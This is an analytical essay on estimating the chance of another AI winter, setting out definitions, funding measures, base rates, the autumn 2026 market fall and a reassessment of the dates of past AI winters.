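# Estimating the chance of another AI winter from past cycles

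## What an AI winter is and why past ones are used to forecast the next

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and interest in it collapse and stay low. Standard histories of the field list two, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993. Each followed a boom in which money and expectations rose fast, and AI is now in its largest boom yet. People who want to know whether another winter is near therefore tend to ask how often winters have come in the past. The question became more urgent in autumn 2026, when AI shares fell steeply. The chip maker Nvidia lost 46% of its market value in seven weeks, according to 虎嗅网's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study whose title roughly means "We studied 914 AI companies and gained a new understanding of bubbles".

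### The 1984 panel

The term "AI winter" became public at the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, when the field was rich. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), by the historian Thomas Haigh, describes a meeting that was starting to feel like a trade show, with startups multiplying, large corporations rushing to set up AI groups, and well-paid jobs for anyone who could claim a few months of experience.

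One session was gloomier, and the association's magazine published it a year later as McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues' *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985). Drew McDermott, a Yale computer scientist, opened it by describing unease among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. He then described a worst case five years ahead. In it, the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, collapses because its self-driving vehicles "fail to roll", and Japan's Fifth Generation project, a state effort to leap ahead in computing, goes nowhere. Every startup fails, big companies lose interest, nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott said some people already called this the "AI Winter", a term modelled on nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that scientists feared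 would follow a nuclear war. He thought both this scenario and a milder version of it unlikely.

Minsky was not on the panel, and McDermott spoke of the term "AI winter" as already in use, but many later accounts credit it to Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, and Roger Schank, a Yale colleague of McDermott's. *Is an 'AI winter' coming?* (2025), by the journalist Jeremy Kahn, is one example. Accounts also often credit the panel with a theory that nobody laid out in the printed discussion, in which pessimism among researchers spreads to the press, the press frightens off funders, and serious research stops. Schank even called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". The encyclopedia entry *AI Winter* (2021) attributes this "domino effect" to Daniel Crevier, a Canadian AI researcher who wrote about the episode afterwards.

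Schank was afraid of big business because companies were staffing AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject. He expected those groups to disappoint, the companies' presidents to complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and the government to lose interest in AI. A forecaster following Crevier's account would look first for researchers losing heart, while one following Schank's would look first for customers not getting what they paid for, even if researchers were as confident as ever.

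Other panellists were less worried. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had built the most famous commercial AI program of the day, saw no reason for disappointed customers to abandon the technology. He expected them to learn what it could do and adjust. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shake-out among the makers of AI machines and software but thought government funding would hold up.

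### The standard chronology

The usual explanation of the 1974–1980 winter is that researchers promised general machine intelligence but delivered programs that worked only on toy problems. The mathematician James Lighthill made that case in a 1973 report, after which Britain withdrew most of its support. In the United States, Congress restricted DARPA, until then the field's main funder, to work with a direct military use.

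The AI winter of 1987–1993 ended a boom in expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as several hundred or more if-then rules. Companies found these programs brittle and expensive to maintain. Haigh reports that by 1989 the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Meanwhile, cheap general-purpose workstations destroyed the market for Lisp machines, the specialised computers that ran such programs, and DARPA moved its funding elsewhere.

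Not everyone accepts this list. In *Implications for AI Research* (2026), Ted Senator keeps both winters but extends the later one to the mid-1990s. Kahn adds a third, when neural networks fell out of favour after a short revival in the late 1980s. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023), Haigh rejects the 1970s winter altogether.

### Base rates and the outside view

Someone about to open a restaurant could estimate its chance of lasting three years from the menu, the street and the cook, or from how many restaurants that opened in the same city a few years ago closed within three years. Those earlier restaurants form a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the current one. The share that closed is the base rate. Forecasters take the outside view when they start from the base rate and then adjust for the particulars, and the inside view when they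 reason from the particulars alone. The argument for starting with the base rate is that nearly every owner has a good story about why their restaurant will do well, including the owners whose restaurants closed.

Most public arguments for and against another AI winter take the inside view. *The Prospect of an AI Winter* summarises William Eden's case that a winter was looming because AI systems were too unreliable. Getting a system right 99.9% of the time is far harder than getting it right 90% of the time, he argued, and self-driving cars had been expected soon for over a decade. Steve Hall of the advisory firm ISG told Sharon Goldman (2025), for *We’re not in an ‘AI winter’*, that "this is early spring" because generative AI was less than three years old and companies were still sensibly testing it. Either argument may be right, but neither includes a count of how often similar booms ended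 badly.

In the 1984 discussion, the panellists mostly reasoned from what they knew of AI's programs, customers and sponsors. Ohlander, asked about DARPA's cut to speech research in the 1970s, put the chance of something similar happening again at "nil". A mathematician in the audience reasoned from other fields instead. Aerospace had boomed after Sputnik and then bust, and mathematics had gone from a shortage of PhDs in the early 1960s to more than it could employ by the end of the decade. The mathematician thought AI was probably heading for a bust too, which the field would survive but many people in the room might not. DARPA gave up its flagship autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987.

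This is only one forecast, and it stands out because we know what happened next. Another panellist, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University, also argued from comparison but reached a different conclusion. American funding for machine translation had dried up after a damning report in 1966, but he thought the field had rested on too few ideas to be a good guide. He preferred the comparison with biotechnology, where people had made incredible claims but the companies had not gone bust, so he expected at worst an "AI dusk". The two forecasts differed mostly because the speakers chose different reference classes, and the outside view does not specify which class to use.

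### Why winters are harder than restaurants

A forecaster estimating how often restaurants close can use hundreds of cases from one city, so a few misclassified ones matter little. If the city's records list 400 openings and ten of the closures are doubtful because the business changed hands or moved across the road, how the forecaster classifies those ten changes the base rate by at most 2.5 percentage points. There have been only two or three AI winters, and if a forecaster counts two and one is doubtful, half of the evidence is doubtful.

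It is also less clear what to divide by when calculating a rate for AI winters than for restaurant closures. Each restaurant that opens is one case, and it either closes within three years or does not. For winters, a forecaster can calculate the share of booms that ended in a winter or the share of years in which a winter began. These rates are not interchangeable, because the rate per boom does not indicate when a winter will start, so an investor cannot use it alone to estimate the chance of one in the next three years.

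Definitions of an AI winter differ. Kahn describes it as a time when enthusiasm wanes and investment dries up. In Senator's description, research money disappears, companies shut down pilot projects, scientists stop using the word "AI" in their proposals, and articles appear on why the technology failed. These things need not happen together, so people who define a winter by different combinations of them can draw opposite conclusions from the same history.

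In August 2025 the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper quoted by Kahn, declared that "The next AI winter is coming." The same month the blogger Carlos Fenollosa (2025), looking at the same past, wrote in *The end of the winters* that a new winter of the old kind "seems pretty much impossible". He argued that the earlier winters left researchers with mostly useless models, whereas today's models would stay useful for decades even if they never improved by another 1%. But he also believed that AI companies were overvalued, and that researchers would turn to smaller and more efficient models if capital dried up. Someone who defines a winter by funding would call that a winter, while Fenollosa calls it an "AI autumn", so a good part of his disagreement with the headline is about what counts as a winter.

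The belief that winters come on a schedule is just as imprecise. In Mind Matters' *AI Winter Is Coming* (2018), the software architect Brendan Dixon wrote that "roughly every decade since the late 1960s" had brought a hopeful surge in AI. Each surge then failed on practical problems, and research funding fell. One crash a decade would have made about five by 2018, but the standard chronology has two. Dixon did not expect another winter, since he thought much of the technology now worked and people would keep paying for it. But a year later, in Mind Matters' *Just a light frost—or AI winter?*, he remembered having written that the hype would "likely give way to yet another AI winter".

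The hardest question is whether the past cases resemble the present one at all. Investment is far larger now. Senator puts corporate AI investment at more than $252 billion in 2024, against estimates of around $1 billion a year for the expert-systems boom at its 1985 peak. The specialised hardware of the 1980s was made in small numbers, mostly for research laboratories, whereas today's comes from some of the best-capitalised corporations in existence. Kahn stresses that funding is now almost entirely private, so no single agency can end the boom by withdrawing its money, and that ordinary people use the products. He put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 700 million in 2025.

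These are good reasons to adjust a base rate, though perhaps by less than they first suggest. Private funding distinguishes the present from the 1970s much more than from the 1980s, when companies and venture capitalists also invested heavily and then lost patience. 虎嗅网 reports that the boom's main source of funding has shifted from venture capital to the balance sheets of large technology companies and to debt, which ties any retreat more closely to the wider economy. Kahn himself sees a parallel between the data centres and 1987. Lisp machines lost their purpose when cheaper computers could do the same work, and small models that run on modest hardware could likewise make some of the data centres now being built unnecessary. That had not happened by late 2026, and the four largest spenders had raised their capital expenditure to 2.44% of American GDP.

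A forecaster with too few cases can also widen the reference class. In *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, Warren and Gildea (2026) draw on Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. It includes about 200 booms that needed a physical buildout, such as British bicycles in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. Many of these cases are much less like AI, however, and Warren and Gildea describe the busts by the fall in share prices, which is different from a long shortage of research funding. A narrower class would contain more similar cases, but fewer of them.

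None of this makes the record useless. Two or three winters in seventy years still tell a forecaster something, for instance that winters are neither annual events nor unheard of, and the outside view is at least a check on whichever story about the present happens to be persuasive this month. The estimate goes in this order:

1. Fix a definition of a winter that someone can measure, before looking at how many winters it yields.
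2. Count the past winters that meet the definition, and date their beginnings.
3. Turn the count into a probability for a stated period, with a range wide enough for so few cases.
4. Test whether winters come at regular intervals. If they do, the time since the last one matters.
5. Bring in larger samples of comparable booms.
6. Compare the result with prediction markets, bets, surveys and published forecasts, checking which definition each one uses.
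7. Combine the estimates, and only then adjust for what is different about the present boom.

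## Choosing a definition that can be measured

The usual descriptions of an AI winter, such as the one in the encyclopedia entry *AI Winter*, give no minimum size or duration for the fall in funding and interest, so nobody can use them to count winters. A forecaster has to choose a quantity to measure, set both minimums, and say whether the reason for the fall matters.

In *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher on AI governance, argues that a winter must include a fall in funding, and that a loss of interest or excitement is not enough. Funding is also easier to measure than interest because it leaves more records that people can add up. But people who announce winters point to very different evidence, including government grants, venture capital, share prices, emptier conferences and research that seems stuck.

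### Five measures

Public research funding is the best measure for the early history, since governments paid for most AI research in the 1970s. A fall in it shows that officials have lost faith in the field or found other priorities. Today it is a small share of AI funding. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the United States spent about $20.4 billion of public money on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024. That averages $1.7 billion a year, compared with $285.9 billion of American private investment in 2025 alone, so even cancelling every grant would hardly change the total. The figures also come late, since the 2026 edition stops at 2024. In China, grants are a poor guide because the state also backs AI firms through "guidance funds", investment funds that are meant to earn a return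 as well as serve policy. These put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

For the present boom, private investment is closer than corporate investment to what people mean by funding. Stanford HAI publishes yearly figures for both, using data from the company Quid. Private investment covers venture capital and similar deals with AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Corporate investment adds mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings. A takeover therefore raises the corporate figure without giving any researcher new money. In Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022), four takeovers in healthcare and cybersecurity, worth a total of about $57 billion, account for roughly a third of all corporate AI investment in 2021.

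Neither series includes what big technology companies spend on their own research and data centres. Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026), which republishes the corporate series, lists this spending among its exclusions. The gap is serious because these companies now fund much of the boom themselves, and their spending could halve without changing either series.

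Other compilers count different investments. Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence (estimated)* (2025) uses figures from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington. They cover only certain private equity deals, probably understate the total and end in 2023. The choice of compiler matters even more for China. The Chinese start-up database IT桔子 records about 150 billion yuan (roughly $21 billion) of AI funding in 2025, while Stanford HAI records $12.4 billion. 动察Beating, a publisher on the Chinese messaging app WeChat, reports the first figure in its study of 914 AI companies, which 虎嗅网 republished. 动察Beating explains that Stanford's figures mostly cover commercial venture capital and leave out most state funds, local industrial funds and new share sales by listed companies.

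Share prices are the fastest measure, and they show what investors expect AI companies to earn, but it is hard to tell why they moved. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the technology-heavy Nasdaq exchange, entered a bear market (a fall of at least 20% from its peak) in April 2025, after new American tariffs. That fall did not mark the start of an AI winter, since private AI investment more than doubled that year.

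Activity in the field can be measured by counting people and papers, which shows whether researchers are still joining, something that measures of money can miss. The clearest case is attendance at the conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, which fell 74%, from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993, according to 动察Beating. On the prediction site Manifold, users can forecast the year in which a modern equivalent, the average number of papers submitted to eight leading AI conferences, will first decline. Submissions had risen almost without interruption since at least 2014.

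These counts come out once a year and usually lag behind funding, because students finish their degrees and write up projects that someone has already paid for. They can also be too low or too high. Researchers who rename their work to avoid the word "AI" drop out of the count even if their research hasn't changed. AI writing tools could keep submissions rising after the number of researchers has begun to fall.

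Technical progress, the last measure, is the one researchers care about most and the hardest to use. Results appear quickly, but there is no agreed scale for progress in general, and funding does not follow it closely. One substitute is to compare progress with promises. 动察Beating collected 239 public predictions about AI that named a target year. Of these, 13 had come true on time, 5 had come true late, 17 had come true in part and 89 had not come true. For those 89, the median wait so far was 3.7 times as long as predicted. Self-driving cars were the most common subject, with 95 predictions, of which 6 had come true. Missed promises may be necessary for a winter, but they are far too common to date one. If they caused winters, AI would have been in one for most of its history. Investors even came back to self-driving, with $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, more than at the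 previous peak in 2021.

### How far funding must fall

AI investment has fallen substantially only once in the modern record, after 2021. According to Stanford HAI's current figures, global private investment fell from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $113.0 billion in 2022 and $104.3 billion in 2023, then recovered to $151.5 billion in 2024 and jumped to $344.7 billion in 2025. Corporate investment fell further, from $360.7 billion in 2021 to $201.0 billion in 2023. Whether this was a winter depends on the threshold, the series and whether the fall is measured over one year or from peak to trough.

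| Series and period | Change | Winter at 25%? | Winter at 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2021 to 2022 | −22% | No | No |
| Private investment, 2021 to 2023 | −28% | Yes | No |
| Corporate investment, 2021 to 2022 | −30% | Yes | No |
| Corporate investment, 2021 to 2023 | −44% | Yes | No |
| Corporate investment, 2021 to 2023, after inflation | about −50% | Yes | Borderline |
| Corporate investment, 2014 to 2015, as published in 2022 | −49% | Yes | No |
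| Corporate investment, 2014 to 2015, as published since 2023 | +34% | No | No |

American consumer prices rose by about 12% between 2021 and 2023, so the 44% fall in corporate investment becomes about 50% in constant dollars, the unit Our World in Data uses for this series. If a forecaster sets the threshold for a winter at a 50% fall without specifying nominal or constant dollars, one could argue either way about whether this fall meets it.

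The two rows for 2014 and 2015 describe the same event. Grunewald, looking for precedents for a large fall, cited a 49% drop in corporate AI investment between those years. That figure matches the 2022 edition of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report*, the latest available when Grunewald wrote, which has $29.17 billion for 2014 and $14.99 billion for 2015. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) revised these to $19.04 billion and $25.43 billion, which is a rise, and described 2022 as the first year since 2013 in which corporate investment had declined. The 2026 edition keeps the revised numbers, so the data no longer include the best modern precedent for a near-halving of AI investment.

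Quid keeps widening the set of companies it tracks, as the 2023 edition notes. That would explain why the 2015 figure rose. The 2014 figure fell by a third, though, so Quid must also have removed deals, reclassified them or moved them between years. For example, Microsoft's $19.8 billion takeover of the speech-recognition company Nuance counts towards 2021 in the 2022 edition and towards 2022 in the 2023 edition.

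The figures for more recent years have also changed. Corporate investment in 2021 is listed as $176.5 billion in the 2022 edition, $276.1 billion in the 2023 edition and $360.7 billion in the 2026 edition. The fall in private investment from 2021 to 2022 was 27% in the 2023 edition and is 22% now. Someone who defined a winter as a yearly fall of at least 25% would have recorded one in spring 2023 and would have to delete it today.

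A 25% threshold would also count 2022 through 2024 as an AI winter, because corporate investment stayed at least 25% below its 2021 level in all three years. Yet ChatGPT came out during that period, and the largest boom in the field's history began. 动察Beating's data show that the boom and the decline occurred in different parts of the industry. Companies building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, raised about $1.1 billion in 2022 and $18 billion in 2023, while funding for business automation software fell by 86% from its 2021 peak over the following two years. Those automation start-ups could reasonably call it a winter, so a definition must also specify that it applies to AI as a whole.

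### A single index

A forecaster can also combine several measures into one number. Anthony (2018), in *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus in June 2018 to predict the value of such an index at the end of 2021. Forecasting closed on 1 January 2021, a year before that date. The combined forecast of the 79 participants was −0.632, and the actual value was −0.5.

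The forecasters came fairly close to the actual value and got its sign right. But the index's zero point and sign are conventions, so without the formula nobody can tell from the two numbers whether conditions for AI improved or worsened. Investment data suggest that they improved. Corporate AI investment rose from $79.6 billion in 2018 to $360.7 billion in 2021 on the current figures, so a negative value on a "winter index" most likely means that conditions had moved away from a winter. This is an inference from investment alone, and a component of the index that had little to do with money could have pushed it the other way.

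The "temperature index" that 动察Beating built in 2026 is easier to interpret because its parts are explicit. It averages five indicators:

- the time between a company's funding rounds;
- the yearly growth in valuations;
- the share of rounds at a lower valuation than the one before;
- the share of rounds worth $1 billion or more;
- AI's share of American venture capital.

The index compares each year with the median for 2016 to 2026, and higher numbers mean hotter conditions. It was −0.13 in 2021, 1.01 in 2025 and 2.43 in 2026. If any one indicator is left out, 2026 is still the hottest year.

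The comparison period contains no winter by any strict definition, so −0.13 means only that 2021 scored slightly below the middle of a strong decade, even though AI investment reached a then-record level that year. All five indicators also describe private deals, so the index would miss a collapse in share prices, research activity or data centre construction until it affected venture capital deals. Combining the indicators into one number saves readers from weighing them against each other, but someone still has to choose the weights, and the final number doesn't show them.

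### Whether cause and length matter

动察Beating blames the fall after 2021 on higher interest rates, a slump in technology shares and the retreat of SPACs, shell companies that raise money on the stock market to buy a private firm. Our World in Data also warns that interest rates and investor sentiment can move AI investment for reasons not specific to AI. Someone who defines a winter as a negative judgment of the technology would exclude this episode whatever the threshold.

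The same person would presumably leave out cuts caused by a war, a legal ban or a deliberate slowdown, such as an agreement between governments to limit the training of powerful models on safety grounds. The usual account of the two winters supports this reading, since it attributes them to broken promises. If the definition included every collapse, "AI winter" would cover both a future in which AI does not work well enough to pay for itself and a very different one in which it works so well that governments hold it back.

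I would still count them, mostly because causes are hard to separate afterwards and even harder to separate at the time. In the 1970s, for example, Congress restricted DARPA by law to work with a direct military use, which was only partly a judgement on AI. A definition that strictly required disappointment with AI would therefore put the American half of the first winter in doubt, and there are too few past winters to exclude half of one over a dispute about motives. The effect on a company that runs out of money or a doctoral student whose grant ends is also the same whatever the cause.

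The sensible rule is to count every collapse and record its cause, so that anyone interested only in collapses caused by disappointment can count just those. Whichever rule a forecaster picks has to apply to both the past and the future. Counting only past collapses caused by disappointment, then using that count to forecast collapses of any kind, gives an estimate that is too low.

Both standard winters lasted six years, but if the definition required six years, no one could identify a winter until it had lasted that long. Future cycles may also be shorter. *Another AI Winter*, a blog post from the time of Microsoft's first $1 billion investment in OpenAI, argues that booms and busts should be shorter than before because companies get feedback faster than academic funders do. But without a minimum length, a single year without large takeovers could count as a winter.

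A reasonable working definition of an AI winter is a period when total public and private funding for AI stays at least 50% below its previous peak, after inflation, for two calendar years in a row, whatever the cause. The fall in corporate investment after 2021 does not meet this definition. After inflation, corporate investment was about 35% below its 2021 peak in 2022, about 50% below in 2023 and about 39% below in 2024, so it reached the 50% threshold in at most one year.

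This is somewhat circular, because the early 2020s help set the line that decides whether they count as a winter. The problem is less serious because hardly anyone thinks AI was in a winter while ChatGPT was gaining its first hundred million users. Grunewald, who used a 50% fall with no minimum length, accepted in a reply to a reader that this might be too inclusive, since investment could halve without the result looking much like a winter.

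### Autumn 2026

The five measures gave conflicting results in the last months of 2026. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reported that Nvidia's shares peaked on 6 October and had lost 47.5% by 20 November. Over the same weeks, the broader Nasdaq Composite fell 17.9% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, 11.6%.

Many people then said the Nasdaq 100 was in a bear market, which was very nearly true. On 25 November the index fell as much as 4.7% during trading, to 20% below its early October record, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 凤凰网's *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026) (roughly, "Nasdaq 100 nears a bear market as $8.5 trillion goes up in smoke"). It recovered slightly to close at 25,110.80, just under 20% below the record, based on the figures in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nasdaq 100 sits just half a point from official bear market territory*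 (2026). Investors usually go by closing prices, so that day did not confirm a bear market.

By Friday 4 December the index had regained some ground, despite falling that day. It stood at 26,993 in the afternoon (Ivanov, 2026, *Nasdaq 100 falls 2.2% as Nvidia drops 7.6% on AI profit doubts*) and closed down 2.38% (*Börse heute*, 2026), about 14% below its record. Nvidia was trading at $139.08, about 43% below its all-time high of $243.37 (*Nvidia-Aktie mit -32%*, 2026).

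It is unclear how much of this was about AI. Bomey lists tighter credit and doubts about whether AI spending can last, but also a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an investigation of the company's accounting by the American securities regulator. Nvidia had just reported strong earnings and raised its revenue forecast for 2027. When Huang returned to the job after a brief departure, the shares rose 31% in a day, according to 凤凰网. A share price that can move that much because one man returns to his job is a poor measure of a whole field's prospects. But the worries about spending were also real, as 凤凰网 reports that AI spending had pushed the cash flow of Alphabet, Meta and Amazon below zero.

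Private investment was at a record high. In 动察Beating's database, frontier model companies raised $294.2 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, compared with $93.1 billion in all of 2025. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market on 19 November, more than all corporate AI investment in 2018. Its shares fell below the offer price of $83 the following Tuesday. The offering will count as a large addition to 2026 AI investment in Stanford HAI's broader series, but people watching share prices saw it as a sign that the boom was failing.

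The other three measures showed no winter, but two of them could hardly have shown one so soon. Public funding figures for 2026 did not yet exist, and paper counts could not reflect the fall in shares because authors had submitted their papers for the year's conferences before it happened. The third measure, technical progress, remained fast.

| Definition | Met by 4 December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Nvidia shares at least 25% below their peak | Yes, about 43% below |
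| Nasdaq 100 at least 20% below its peak | No, though it touched the line on 25 November |
| Private AI investment at least 25% below its peak | No, it was at a record |
| Fewer papers at the main AI conferences | No sign of it, but the data predate the fall in shares |
| Funding 50% below its peak for two calendar years | No, and it could not be met before the end of 2028 |

### Why people recognise an onset late

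If a winter did begin in October 2026, the yearly investment figures should first show it about a year and a half later. The total for 2026 includes nine months of boom and will probably be a record, and the first full year of decline would be 2027. Figures for 2027 should arrive around April 2028, because Stanford HAI publishes its yearly report in spring and Our World in Data expects its next update in April 2027. Under the two-year rule, confirmation would come in spring 2029 at the earliest. Even then the numbers would be provisional, since Quid's revisions have already removed one 49% fall from the data.

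Signals that arrive faster than annual data can lead people to call winters that never come. In December 2019, Mind Matters reported that panellists at a leading AI conference said the field was already cooling. Corporate AI investment more than doubled the next year. The Nasdaq 100's bear market of April 2025 would have been another false alarm. Annual data can also mislead, because they arrive late. The 2023 edition, published that spring, showed that corporate investment had dropped by roughly a third, but the boom that followed ChatGPT had begun months earlier.

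The delay also has a more basic cause, which better data would not remove. An onset is the start of a fall that turns out to be both deep and long, and in its first months a long fall looks the same as a short one. In early December 2026, nobody could tell whether the fall in AI shares was the start of a winter or a brief correction. Any forecast made then has to include some chance that a winter had already begun.

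## Counting and dating the past winters

The working definition of a winter requires yearly totals of AI funding, and Stanford HAI's series starts in 2013, so forecasters can't apply the definition directly to the twentieth century. For earlier decades, the evidence is cancelled contracts, bankruptcies, membership lists and the memories of people who lost grants. Forecasters can still use it to ask what fell in each candidate winter, in which country and by how much, and whether the rest of the field fell too.

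### Machine translation after 1966

The American government began paying for machine translation on a large scale in 1954, mostly because it wanted to read Russian documents quickly. Ten years later its sponsors were unhappy with the results, and the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the CIA set up a panel of scientists, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). In November 1966 the panel reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation, cost twice as much and had no predictable prospect of becoming useful. The government had spent about $20 million by then. Most of the funding then stopped, although the usual histories give no yearly figures for the decline.

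The onset can be dated to the month, but the end is uncertain because the historian John Hutchins gives three different lengths for the gap. His *ALPAC* (1996) puts it at "some twenty years", and *Machine translation over fifty years* (2001) puts it at "more than a decade". *Machine Translation* has most funding ending for "the next decade" and research reviving in the 1980s. The end could therefore fall anywhere between 1976 and 1986.

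ALPAC wanted the government to keep supporting the subject. The National Academies' edition of its report includes a recommendation, endorsed by the panel, to spend $2.5 million to $3 million a year on research in computational linguistics, the study of human language with computers, at four or five centres. The $20 million already spent averages about $1.7 million a year over twelve years, so sponsors who followed the advice would probably have raised their research spending.

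This collapse affected one line of research, and Khlyustova writes in *From the Magnetic Drum to the Babylonian Fish* that the pessimism was mainly in the United States. In the same decade ARPA, the Pentagon agency later renamed DARPA, was generously funding AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford. The one hint of a wider slowdown is in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, where Haigh uses Google's Ngram Viewer to chart how often English-language books mention "artificial intelligence". Growth in mentions stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s and recovered by 1970, although most histories treat the period as a golden age.

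### Neural networks after 1969

A neural network learns by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections between simple units. The best-known early one, Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, had 512 adjustable weights between a 400-pixel camera and eight outputs, and the American military paid for it. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their book *Perceptrons* that a network with a single layer of weights cannot learn some very simple patterns, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Researchers already knew that extra layers would remove the limit, but nobody knew how to train them.

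Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook says that funding for neural networks "soon dwindled to almost nothing". Muehlhauser (2016) quotes this in a study of past AI booms for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Nobody seems to have put a figure on the fall, but it also shows in textbooks. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* reports that Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook, the most widely adopted of its time, never mentioned neural networks, and that Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences.

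The neural network winter began in 1969 or the early 1970s. The earliest plausible end is 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* how to train networks with several layers. A much later end is also defensible, because Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes neural networks as marginal until the 2010s despite a flurry of interest in the mid-1990s. Kahn's extra winter, which followed the revival of the late 1980s, falls between these two end dates. It overlaps heavily with the general winter that began in 1987, so it hardly counts as a separate event.

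The collapse after 1969 hurt the researchers involved, but AI as a whole did not shrink. Minsky's laboratory, which followed the rival symbolic approach of manipulating symbols by rules of logic, was among the best funded in the world. Some of the decline was also a change of label. Many people who worked on learning from data thought of themselves as pattern-recognition researchers, often in engineering schools, and had never depended on AI's reputation.

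### The 1970s in Britain and the United States

The best-documented funding cut of the 1970s was in Britain. The Science Research Council, a public funder, commissioned a report from James Lighthill. Haigh writes that the council did this specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre. Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of computing that helped to analyse the brain, but he opposed the ambitious work meant to unite them in a new science of machine intelligence.

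After the report appeared in 1973, Britain ended support at all but two universities, according to one of the histories that Muehlhauser compared. Other accounts say three universities kept it, namely Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, describes a British "dark ages" that lasted ten years. Recovery came in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a £350 million research effort launched in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. The British winter therefore ran from 1973 or 1974 to 1983, ending three years later than the conventional date of 1980.

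The American cuts are harder to date. Congress restricted ARPA to military work through the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 and a further law in 1973. But 1969 is too early for the start of the winter, because in 1971 the agency began an ambitious five-year speech-understanding programme. It cancelled a $3 million-a-year speech contract at Carnegie Mellon in 1974. The roboticist Hans Moravec later told Daniel Crevier that people at DARPA had talked of teaching some researchers a lesson by cutting their $2 million-a-year contracts to almost nothing.

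Phillips dates the start of DARPA's decline later, to the late 1970s, when the research had not produced anything clearly useful to the military. The agency had also switched from funding institutions and individuals to funding specific projects, according to Phillips's interview with Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory for many years. The latest defensible start for the American winter is therefore about 1978, which makes the winter two years long if it ended in 1980, the conventional date. If it instead ended when large public programmes returned, the end date is 1983, when both DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative and Alvey were launched.

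Historians disagree even about which decade the winter fell in. Muehlhauser found that Russell and Norvig label 1966–1973 "a dose of reality", while Nils Nilsson, who spent those years as an AI researcher at SRI in California, calls roughly 1975–1985 "boomtimes". Nilsson's period contains most of the supposed winter.

### Haigh's case against a first winter

Haigh objects that the cuts hit a few famous laboratories while the wider field grew. ARPA had funded well-connected groups without formal competition or any promise of specific results. Most of its AI money went to MIT and Stanford, with Carnegie Mellon joining them by the 1970s. Researchers from those places were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, so their bad years came to be remembered as bad years for the whole field. Haigh also thinks that the idea of a 1970s winter comes more from online summaries than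 from scholarly history.

His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Membership grew about 19% a year before the Lighthill report and about 23% a year after it, during what should have been the worst of the winter. Total ACM membership grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven ACM members belonged to SIGART.

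Other evidence also suggests that the field grew during the 1970s. The main international AI conference had nearly 1,000 registrants in 1977. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* identifies seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977, whereas earlier courses had relied on collections of articles. In 1979, AI researchers founded their own national association.

The evidence on publications is thinner. Haigh suspects that a count of research papers would show steady growth, but he does not provide one. His evidence is the Ngram chart, which shows "artificial intelligence" becoming more common in books throughout the 1970s. But books mention a field for many reasons, including to attack it, and several books critical of AI appeared in those years.

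He has no yearly figures for funding and instead argues about causes. He finds it unclear how a report aimed at one controversial Scottish laboratory could have set off an international collapse, or whether it did. He also notes that responsibility for basic research was moving from the Pentagon to the NSF, so the NSF may have replaced some of the money researchers lost from DARPA.

### The reply

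The British cuts are the easiest part of the standard account to defend. The government withdrew support from nearly every university working on AI and took a decade to restore it, and the membership numbers of an American society have no bearing on that.

The reply for the United States rests on testimony. In a 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes, Winston recalled "the days when it was difficult to get funding for AI", when researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He feared that a new fad would bring great disappointment, "as happened before". He said this long before anyone had a theory of AI winters to defend. Moravec's story about DARPA is consistent with his account, as are the remarks of the 1984 panel, whose members treated the cut to speech research as a known episode that might happen again.

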